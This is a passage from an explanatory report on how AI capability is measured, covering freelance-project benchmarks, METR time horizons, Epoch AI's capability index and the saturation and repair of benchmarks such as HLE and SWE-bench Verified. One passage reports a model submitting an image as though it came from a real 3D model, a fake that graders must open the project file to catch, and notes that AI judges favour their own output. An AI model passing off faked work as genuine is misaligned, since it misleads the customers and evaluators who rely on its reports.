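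The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. The projects include game development, architecture and video production, and represent more than 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. Human evaluators see the customer's instructions, the work the customer accepted from a freelancer, and the AI's version. They judge whether it would probably have satisfied the customer too.

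This is a more demanding test than GDPval because the projects are larger and many of the results are designs, videos or 3D models. It still omits much of a freelancer's job, such as finding customers, asking them questions and revising a draft after they complain. The evaluators also have to guess what a customer would have accepted, since the real customer never sees the AI's work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
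|---|---|---|
| Task | One self-contained office assignment | A whole freelance project |
| Usual result | A document, spreadsheet or email | Often a design, video or 3D model |
| What it adds to ordinary benchmarks | Work from many occupations | Work that a customer really paid for |
| What it still leaves out | Finding information inside an organisation, working with colleagues | Talking to the customer, revising drafts |

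Human grading is expensive, but replacing it with AI could introduce new errors. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an image that GPT‑5.5 submitted as if it came from a proper 3D model. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the project file and inspect the shapes, and an AI that can't use the software reliably won't do that. GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. In Epoch AI's tests, models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

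The best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra. This increase is strong evidence of progress at freelance projects, but some of it may come from better harnesses. Commercial harnesses have improved, so the Center for AI Safety now runs each model in the strongest one available for its family.

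These results also provide a small check on Epoch AI's capability index. Mantell and Stewart give Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra the same index score, 169, and the two models also performed almost equally on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 did better on both, with an index score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The index therefore ranked these three models correctly, but nobody could have predicted from a 5-point lead that Fable 5.2 would complete about twice as many projects.

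Fable 5.2 can complete 41% of freelance projects but none of Epoch AI's 11 tasks. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model with a 41% chance at each of 11 independent tasks would fail them all only about three times in a thousand. The more likely reasons are that Epoch AI demands work it could use without corrections, leaves out tasks that models have mastered, and asks for more judgement about what is worth finding out. The share of real work that a model can do therefore depends heavily on whose work it is and who judges it.

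### Whether the gap discredits benchmarks

Such findings lead some people to conclude that benchmark scores mean little. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says on the podcast that in 2020 he would have expected a model scoring 50% on GPQA's difficult science questions to affect the economy far more than such models did. In early 2025, when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI.

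Burnham replies that people expected too much of GPQA. A model that does well on it can probably answer similar science questions, but the benchmark was never designed to predict how much the model would help a working scientist. This is a fair defence of GPQA, but developers and forecasters often use scores to make broader predictions. They mainly need to know how the gap between scores and useful work changes over time.

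Suppose three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark, and the first does usable work on 20% of real tasks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Usable work if the gap is constant | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Usable work if half of all passes are usable | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Usable work if progress has nearly stopped | 20% | 21% | 22% |

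With a constant gap, the score is always 20 points too high but measures every gain correctly. If half of all passes are usable, the gap widens from 20 points to 40 and gains look twice as large as they are, though anyone who knows the share can correct for this by halving the score. In the last row, the score doubles while usefulness barely changes, and readers can't detect this from the score alone.

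METR's figures look most like the case with a constant share. Combining its adjusted and unadjusted trends in the same way as the two averages gives a rise of about 28 points a year in the test score and about 18 in the adjusted acceptance rate. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 58% of the test score. If that share had stayed constant, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than the 9.6 METR measured. So even if the gap really was widening, that doesn't mean a smaller share of the newer models' passing patches was usable. But with five models and such large errors, the share could have risen or fallen without METR detecting it.

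A steady rise in a score can also produce a sudden rise in usefulness. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, a model meets each independently with probability *q*, and the work is usable only if it meets all ten. The probability that the work is usable is then *q*¹⁰, which rises from 11% to 35% when *q* rises from 80% to 90%, and reaches 90% when *q* is 99%. Real requirements aren't independent, but this shows how a model can improve for a long time before it can take over a task, and then become able to quite quickly. Hong and colleagues expect something similar as models reach Epoch AI's full standard on more tasks.

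A conversion from benchmark scores to useful work that was accurate for last year's models may be wrong for this year's. An evaluator tracking the pace of progress should repeat the comparison with each generation of models, keep the tasks that models have already mastered, and have some of the old work graded again to check whether the graders' standards have changed. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of the code they review. If graders become stricter, the acceptance rate could stay flat even as models improve.

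## Reading the pace of progress from scores

The gain in capability that a percentage point represents depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, so a benchmark can rank models correctly and still give a wrong impression of how fast they are improving.

### Equal steps and unequal gains

Fluid Benchmarking uses a logistic curve for a model's chance of answering one question. Whole benchmarks follow a similar curve, with scores rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If *x* is a model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, in arbitrary units, then

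score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each is exactly one unit more capable than the last.

| Model | *x* | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The same step in capability raises the score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range but only from 88% to 95% near the top. Anyone who treated points as amounts of capability would think progress had sped up and then slowed down, even though its pace was constant.

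Solving the formula for *x* undoes the distortion:

*x* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)),

where *s* is the score. Scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, which look like steady progress, become gains of 0.8 and 1.0 units. Scores of 40%, 75% and 80% become gains of 1.5 and 0.3.

This correction works only if the curve is right. Suppose 10% of the tasks are faulty and every model fails them. A model that scores 88% has solved 98% of the sound tasks. That puts it 3.8 units above their difficulty, but the formula gives 2.0. Progress near the top would look much slower than it was.

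### Whether any scale can measure capability

A chart of benchmark scores can show that progress is speeding up only if equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of progress. For most benchmarks, there is no reason to expect this. Their creators collect tasks that are available and hard for current models, and count each task once in the score, so the mix of tasks determines how much progress a point represents.

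Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 300 problems, 60 of which need the same technique. A model that learns the technique gains 20 points. If only six of the 300 problems had needed it, the same model would have gained 2 points. Neither version of the benchmark is wrong, but the size of the gain depends on which problems the creators chose. According to this argument, known as the y-axis problem, scores can still rank models roughly and record milestones, such as the first model to solve a particular problem, but they can't show that progress has doubled in speed or that a model scoring 50% is halfway to mastering mathematics. Averaging many benchmarks may not help, because their creators tend to choose tasks in similar ways.

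Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the stronger claim that no existing measure of AI capability has a good scale. He compares the problem to measuring temperature. Celsius is an interval scale, which means that going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so 20 kelvin is twice as hot as 10. We need at least an interval scale to tell whether AI progress is accelerating.

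Lewis argues that a benchmark score is two steps away from what people care about. The score reflects how well a model answers questions of a certain kind, and that skill in turn reflects, say, mathematical ability. Scores can rank models correctly even if both connections are loose, but the gaps between scores are meaningful only if the connections are nearly exact. A student who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first student 50% better. Similarly, anyone can measure a football player's running speed exactly, but football ability isn't proportional to speed.

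The value of a point also depends on what the system is used for. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent may matter, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it rarely succeeds.

Lewis is right that a chart can't settle whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially, but some questions about pace don't depend on the scale. If one company's model reaches in December the score that its rival's reached in June, the company is six months behind on that benchmark, however the vertical axis is stretched or squeezed.

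### Units with a meaning outside the test

One way to address the y-axis problem is to measure progress in units people already understand, such as hours or money. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

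Hours saved are easier to interpret than a gain in test score, because their meaning doesn't depend on a test's mix of easy and hard questions. However, the result covers one task, and the saving could be much larger or smaller on other work. It also doesn't mean that Fable 5 is 1.8 times as capable.

Money also has a clear meaning, but it can be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. METR (2026) mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, in a January note on the limits of its methods. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate on it. The total value of the jobs a model completes may still matter to an employer, but a rise in that total doesn't show that the model can do harder jobs.

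METR's best-known measure rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The unit is familiar, but each extra hour may not represent the same amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, did so on tasks of about 12 hours. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything before it. Counting doublings makes more sense, although they may not be equal steps either.

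### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much shorter.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

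Each model then attempts each task several times, and software grades the attempts. METR fits the curve

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

A model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of completing every task as long as its time horizon. GPT‑5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

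METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled every six to seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This rough check is close to METR's 3.6 months, considering that the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

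METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the latest models. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the earlier set. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result she called her software forecasts much too conservative, but the 27 hours measured in November is close to her original forecast. One noisy estimate was a poor reason to revise the forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

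Progress is even harder to plot for work without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models have still improved at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. These verdicts are evidence of progress, but they aren't lengths of time, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

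### How the choice of tasks affects horizons

A few tasks can change a model's horizon considerably. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, which lowered the whole curve. That range contained only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

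Public tasks greatly increased Opus 4.6's measured time horizon. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated models' horizons using only its private tasks. Most changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and thinks it is simply good at that kind of work.

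The long-run trend is more robust than any single horizon. When METR (2026) replaced its original tasks with a larger set in January, the doubling time over the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. A trend over a few years depends more on each model, so changing the tasks can make recent progress look noticeably faster.

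Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, although they seem to grow exponentially in other domains too. The gap between tests and ordinary work may be similarly large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from AI companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

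A constant gap of this size would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. This weakens the case for using the METR trend to forecast useful work. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a different trend, though, especially if employees gave them harder work as the models improved.

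### How human timings and the 50% threshold affect horizons

METR estimates that 80% of people's individual attempts take a time within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

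Misjudging every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the measured pace of progress. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same. But the measured pace is wrong if the error is proportionally larger for longer tasks. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but only the best people attempted its "eight-hour" tasks, which would take a typical professional 16 hours. A model that advanced from the first group to the second would have gone through four doublings, not three, and the measured doubling time would be a third too long.

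ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. METR acknowledges that it lacks human timings for most of its longer tasks, and that systematic errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run trend is less vulnerable to such errors because it covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

The choice of a 50% success rate makes an enormous difference to the level. Setting *P* to 80% in METR's formula gives

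80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. Someone who needs a model to succeed four times out of five should therefore expect it to handle only much shorter tasks. But if *β* is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. It can't check this at 99%, because that would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

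The assumed logistic curve can also lower a model's horizon when its performance improves. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks. Such failures are almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve was flatter and crossed 50% at a longer task length.

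In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They analysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 older tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. It hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly in line with the number of doublings. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

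So horizons exaggerated progress while models were passing through that range, as GPT‑4 was with its horizon of about four minutes. This exaggeration doesn't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, when the best horizons were already about an hour. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Time horizons require someone to time or estimate every task. Epoch AI, working with two researchers at Google DeepMind, took a different approach in its Rosetta Stone paper, estimating difficulty from models' scores alone. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, it assumes

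score = *σ*(*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*C*ₘ is the model's capability and *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, *α*ᵦ, is how quickly the score rises with capability. It is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely.

Old and new models rarely take the same tests, but models in between can connect them. Suppose models B and C took both an old test and a new one:

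| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | 95% | 50% |
| D | | 88% |

If the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the capabilities of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 3. On the new test, B's 27% corresponds to *x* = −1 and C's 50% to *x* = 0. B and C differ by one unit in both capability and *x*, so the new test's slope is 1. Its difficulty is 3, the same as C's capability, because C scores 50%. D's 88% corresponds to *x* = 2, so its capability is 5. D is therefore five units more capable than A, although they have no test in common.

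The result depends heavily on the models that connect the two tests. If C had scored 73% on the new test, the same calculation would give that test a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. D's estimated capability would then be 3.5, and its lead over C would shrink from two units to half a unit, even with D's score unchanged. The connecting models also tend to score near the top of the old test, where small errors in a score change the capability estimate most. Raising C's old score from 95% to 97% would add half a unit to its estimated capability.

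Epoch AI estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT‑5 scored about 2.7 on that scale and, as Lewis notes, 150 on a later one. A model with twice another's score on either scale is not necessarily twice as capable. But the relative sizes of the gaps between scores stay the same when the units change. GPT‑4 had a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT‑5 2.65, so o1-mini was about halfway between the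 other two on either scale.

Even those gaps depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well but give different distances between models. He considers this a fairly small problem for the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so a different curve would mostly change the details.

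A larger drawback of using one number for capability is that it hides differences such as the Claude models' relative strength as agents and weakness in vision. If a company improves only its models' coding, the index will rise more when the collection contains many coding benchmarks. How fast the index rises therefore depends partly on which benchmarks people build.

### Detecting an acceleration

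To look for an acceleration, a researcher can plot the index against release dates and compare a single straight line with two lines of different slopes. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.67. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well (*R*² = 0.85), through the formula

time horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

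A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by *e*^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. The two charts look very different but show the same pace of progress.

Both measures also show progress speeding up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR's estimate was still tenfold a year.

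Lewis suspects the acceleration in 2024 may come from the measurements. People design benchmarks to separate the current best models, so the tests change with the models. If new tests focus on what new models do well, scores can rise faster even when general capability is improving at the same pace as before. The index and the time horizons could share this fault, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence.

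A sudden change of pace in the scores is still better evidence that progress really changed speed than a gradual one. Suppose the pace suddenly doubles in March. Any smooth rescaling stretches the steps just before and just after March by nearly the same amount, so the doubling remains visible. A gradual upward curve, however, can become a straight line on another scale. Even a sudden change can mislead if the scale itself changes abruptly, for instance where one set of tasks gives way to another.

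Companies that trail the leaders could help distinguish a real speedup from a fault in the scale, because they reach the same level of capability later. If their progress sped up on the same date as the leaders', a fault at one point on the scale is an unlikely explanation. If it sped up only when they reached the level where the leaders had sped up, the scale might be at fault, or they might have adopted the leaders' methods late.

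The most consequential recent use of an index is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. A chart of capability can't show this, because better hardware or more staff could produce the same line. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution.

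METR's wide range isn't surprising, given how few models a short period contains. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, and individual models typically fall 2 points above or below the trend. Three models released over six months would give a plausible range for the new rate of about 19 to 41 points a year. Six models over a full year would narrow it to about 25 to 35.

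Different trend lines can fit the same data points. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not necessarily against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The difference matters to forecasters because a one-time jump doesn't raise the pace of later progress. With an earlier pace of 15 points a year, progress at 1.63 times that pace would add 49 points over the next two years, while double the pace would add 60.

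## Deciding whether to keep, repair or replace a benchmark

An evaluator who finds flaws in a benchmark can keep it for a narrower claim, remove or fix tasks, change the grading, or replace it. The choice depends on the claim the score has to support. For example, SWE-bench Verified is still good enough to show that a 2026 model repairs code better than a 2024 one, but not to choose between two of the current leading models.

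| Option | Findings that call for it | Main cost | Comparison with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it for a narrower claim | The flaws undermine one conclusion but not another | Almost nothing | Unaffected |
| Remove or fix tasks | Some tasks are faulty, but the sound ones still separate models | Expert review | Easy to restore after removals if results for each task are public; rewritten tasks need new runs |
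| Change the grading | Leading models nearly all pass, but the quality of their work differs | A new scoring rule | Easy to restore if someone saved the old outputs |
| Replace it | Models have mastered the sound tasks or seen the answers, or the score doesn't predict the work that matters | New tasks, graders and runs | Lost, unless some models take both tests |

### Keeping a benchmark for a narrower claim

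*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement, and how many capable models have reported scores on them. GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, came 140th. The paper suggests using saturated benchmarks only as basic sanity checks. If a developer's new model scores 70% on GSM8K after its predecessor scored 95%, the developer has probably broken something, but a rise from 95% to 96% would mean very little.

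The index ranked Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, first. But the index doesn't check answer keys, and it counts every point that models miss as room for improvement. A question with a wrong answer key can raise a benchmark's rating because models keep failing it.

Greg Burnham argues on Epoch AI's podcast that a benchmark is useful even if models score 100% on it the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. His colleague Tom Adamczewski gives an example from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to recreate a program from its documentation without seeing the code. Models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. One was to recreate a 16,000-line program that converts text into web pages, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks without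 AI.

That result is good evidence that models can write quite large programs when the requirements are exact. Once every new model passes, it doesn't help rank them or measure how fast they are improving.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

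To measure saturation, they compared the best score on each benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE and *S* = *e*^(−*R*²),

where SE is the standard error of the gap. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, *S* was at least 0.7, which the researchers counted as high saturation.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a benchmark with *n* tasks as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 76%. Treating the 500 tasks as about 22 gives a standard error of 12 points and an *S* of 0.90, which falls in the highest of the study's five bands. Using all 500 gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an *S* of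 about 0.10, in the second-lowest band. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The measure also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the highest score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark with five models tied at 30% would count as saturated. An evaluator should be slower to retire such a benchmark, because the scores may spread out again as models improve.

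Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, although this difference alone could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower *S* when the standard error is smaller, and more tasks reduce the standard error.

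Some features that people expect to prevent saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices. Benchmarks with private test data resisted saturation no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. Private data can still prevent models from memorising answers. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. Benchmarks with documented errors were more often saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the errors may not be the cause.

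Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. They also point out that if a saturated benchmark's tasks are sound and cover the skill well, models may simply have mastered it.

### Removing and correcting questions

HLE shows how hard it can be to judge a repair. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from HLE's creators, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, ahead of GPT‑6 Astra with 64%. Both score 78% on reasoning, so Opus 5.5's lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions, where it scores 58% to Astra's 50%.

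Artificial Analysis did not say which questions the creators had removed or report any model's score on both versions. The best score on the leaderboard for the original exam is 54.8%, but the model, settings and grader may all differ, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the repair.

HLE probably needed repair partly because of how its creators chose the questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that a question reached human review only if several leading models got it wrong or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Questions with wrong answer keys pass easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%, and human reviewers would have to catch them.

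The closest evidence on how a repair affects HLE scores comes from physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 202 text-only HLE questions. The audit attributed 86 of 98 rejected answers to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, GPT‑5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

The repair may exaggerate the model's true level, because the audit looked for faults among answers that had been marked wrong. The two averages imply that GPT‑5.6 Sol had passed only about 5% of its attempts at the removed questions, so removing them was almost certain to raise its score. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a review that did not choose questions based on whether models had failed them. It found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 HLE physics questions (16%), compared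 with the audit's 43%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the review left out multiple-choice and simple recall questions and counted only bad reference answers.

In an earlier repair, in April 2025, HLE's creators removed questions in which readers had reported errors and questions whose answers were easy to find online. Scale Labs reported that models' scores stayed about the same. This makes sense because faulty questions barely lower a weak model's score. If 16% of questions have wrong keys and models always fail them, a model that can answer 10% of the sound questions loses 1.6 points, while one that can answer 80% loses 12.8. A benchmark can therefore work well for years and need repair only once models become good at it.

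One round of repair may not be enough. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a separate verified and revised version of the exam. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) describes a further expert review of a sample from that version. Among the 182 problems the reviewers kept, they found 15 wrong official answers. After these were corrected, 11 of the strongest model's answers that had been marked wrong were marked right, which raised its score by 6 points.

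Repairing a benchmark can be much quicker than building a new one. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. A month later, it released a corrected set, with 135 of the 350 problems revised and 12 removed.

Whoever repairs a benchmark should run some models on both versions and publish the scores. Artificial Analysis compared versions when it updated AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, which also left out questions that had become too easy. Readers can use that figure to judge whether a later change in scores is larger than the effect of the update.

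Even questions without errors may fail to separate the best models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions and found that these might distinguish poorly among the strongest models. Correcting the answer keys wouldn't necessarily change that.

### Correcting tests and grading more finely

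*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that benchmarks often saturate because of how they are scored, not because the tasks are too easy. Most coding benchmarks reduce an agent's whole attempt to a pass or a fail. This leaves too little information to separate agents that pass similar numbers of tasks, and gives no credit for work better than the pass mark requires.

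An initial check of whether correcting errors would fix the ranking on SWE-bench Verified applied the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* to the 30 best systems. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 were in a leading group that the benchmark couldn't separate. The correction reduced that group to five.

The exact order remained unreliable. Of 18 neighbouring pairs of systems with different scores, eight swapped places after the correction. About eight also swapped when the researchers randomly deleted about a sixth of each system's passes, roughly the share that the stricter tests reject. Better tests can therefore identify the leading group but not rank the systems within it. Neighbours among the top ten differed by at most 1.4 points, and the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Together, the top ten solved 91% of the tasks, more than any one solved alone, so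 more tasks of similar difficulty could help separate them.

ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose solutions vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, is the clearest example of the limit imposed by a pass mark. Its official score, based on contest performance, separates the top ten models into three groups. Dong and colleagues rescored the same attempts, counting them as passes if they matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became indistinguishable. Nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median contestant, and partial credit below the pass mark didn't help because the differences between the models were above it.

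A higher pass mark didn't solve the problem either. The researchers divided the models by release date and tried several scoring rules on each set:

| Scoring rule | Groups among the top ten, models released by the end of 2025 | Groups among the top ten, later models | Earlier models that score zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if it matches the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass if it matches the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
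| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark made the newer models easier to separate but gave most of the older ones scores of zero, so the scores could no longer show how much models had improved. The graded score worked for both older and newer models. Because there were only 40 contests, the third group among the newer models is less certain than the first two.

The graded score places a result between a simple baseline and a strong human or expert reference. For a quantity *J* such as speed, with a baseline of *J*₀ and a reference of *J*ᵣ, it is

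score = log(*J*/*J*₀)/log(*J*ᵣ/*J*₀).

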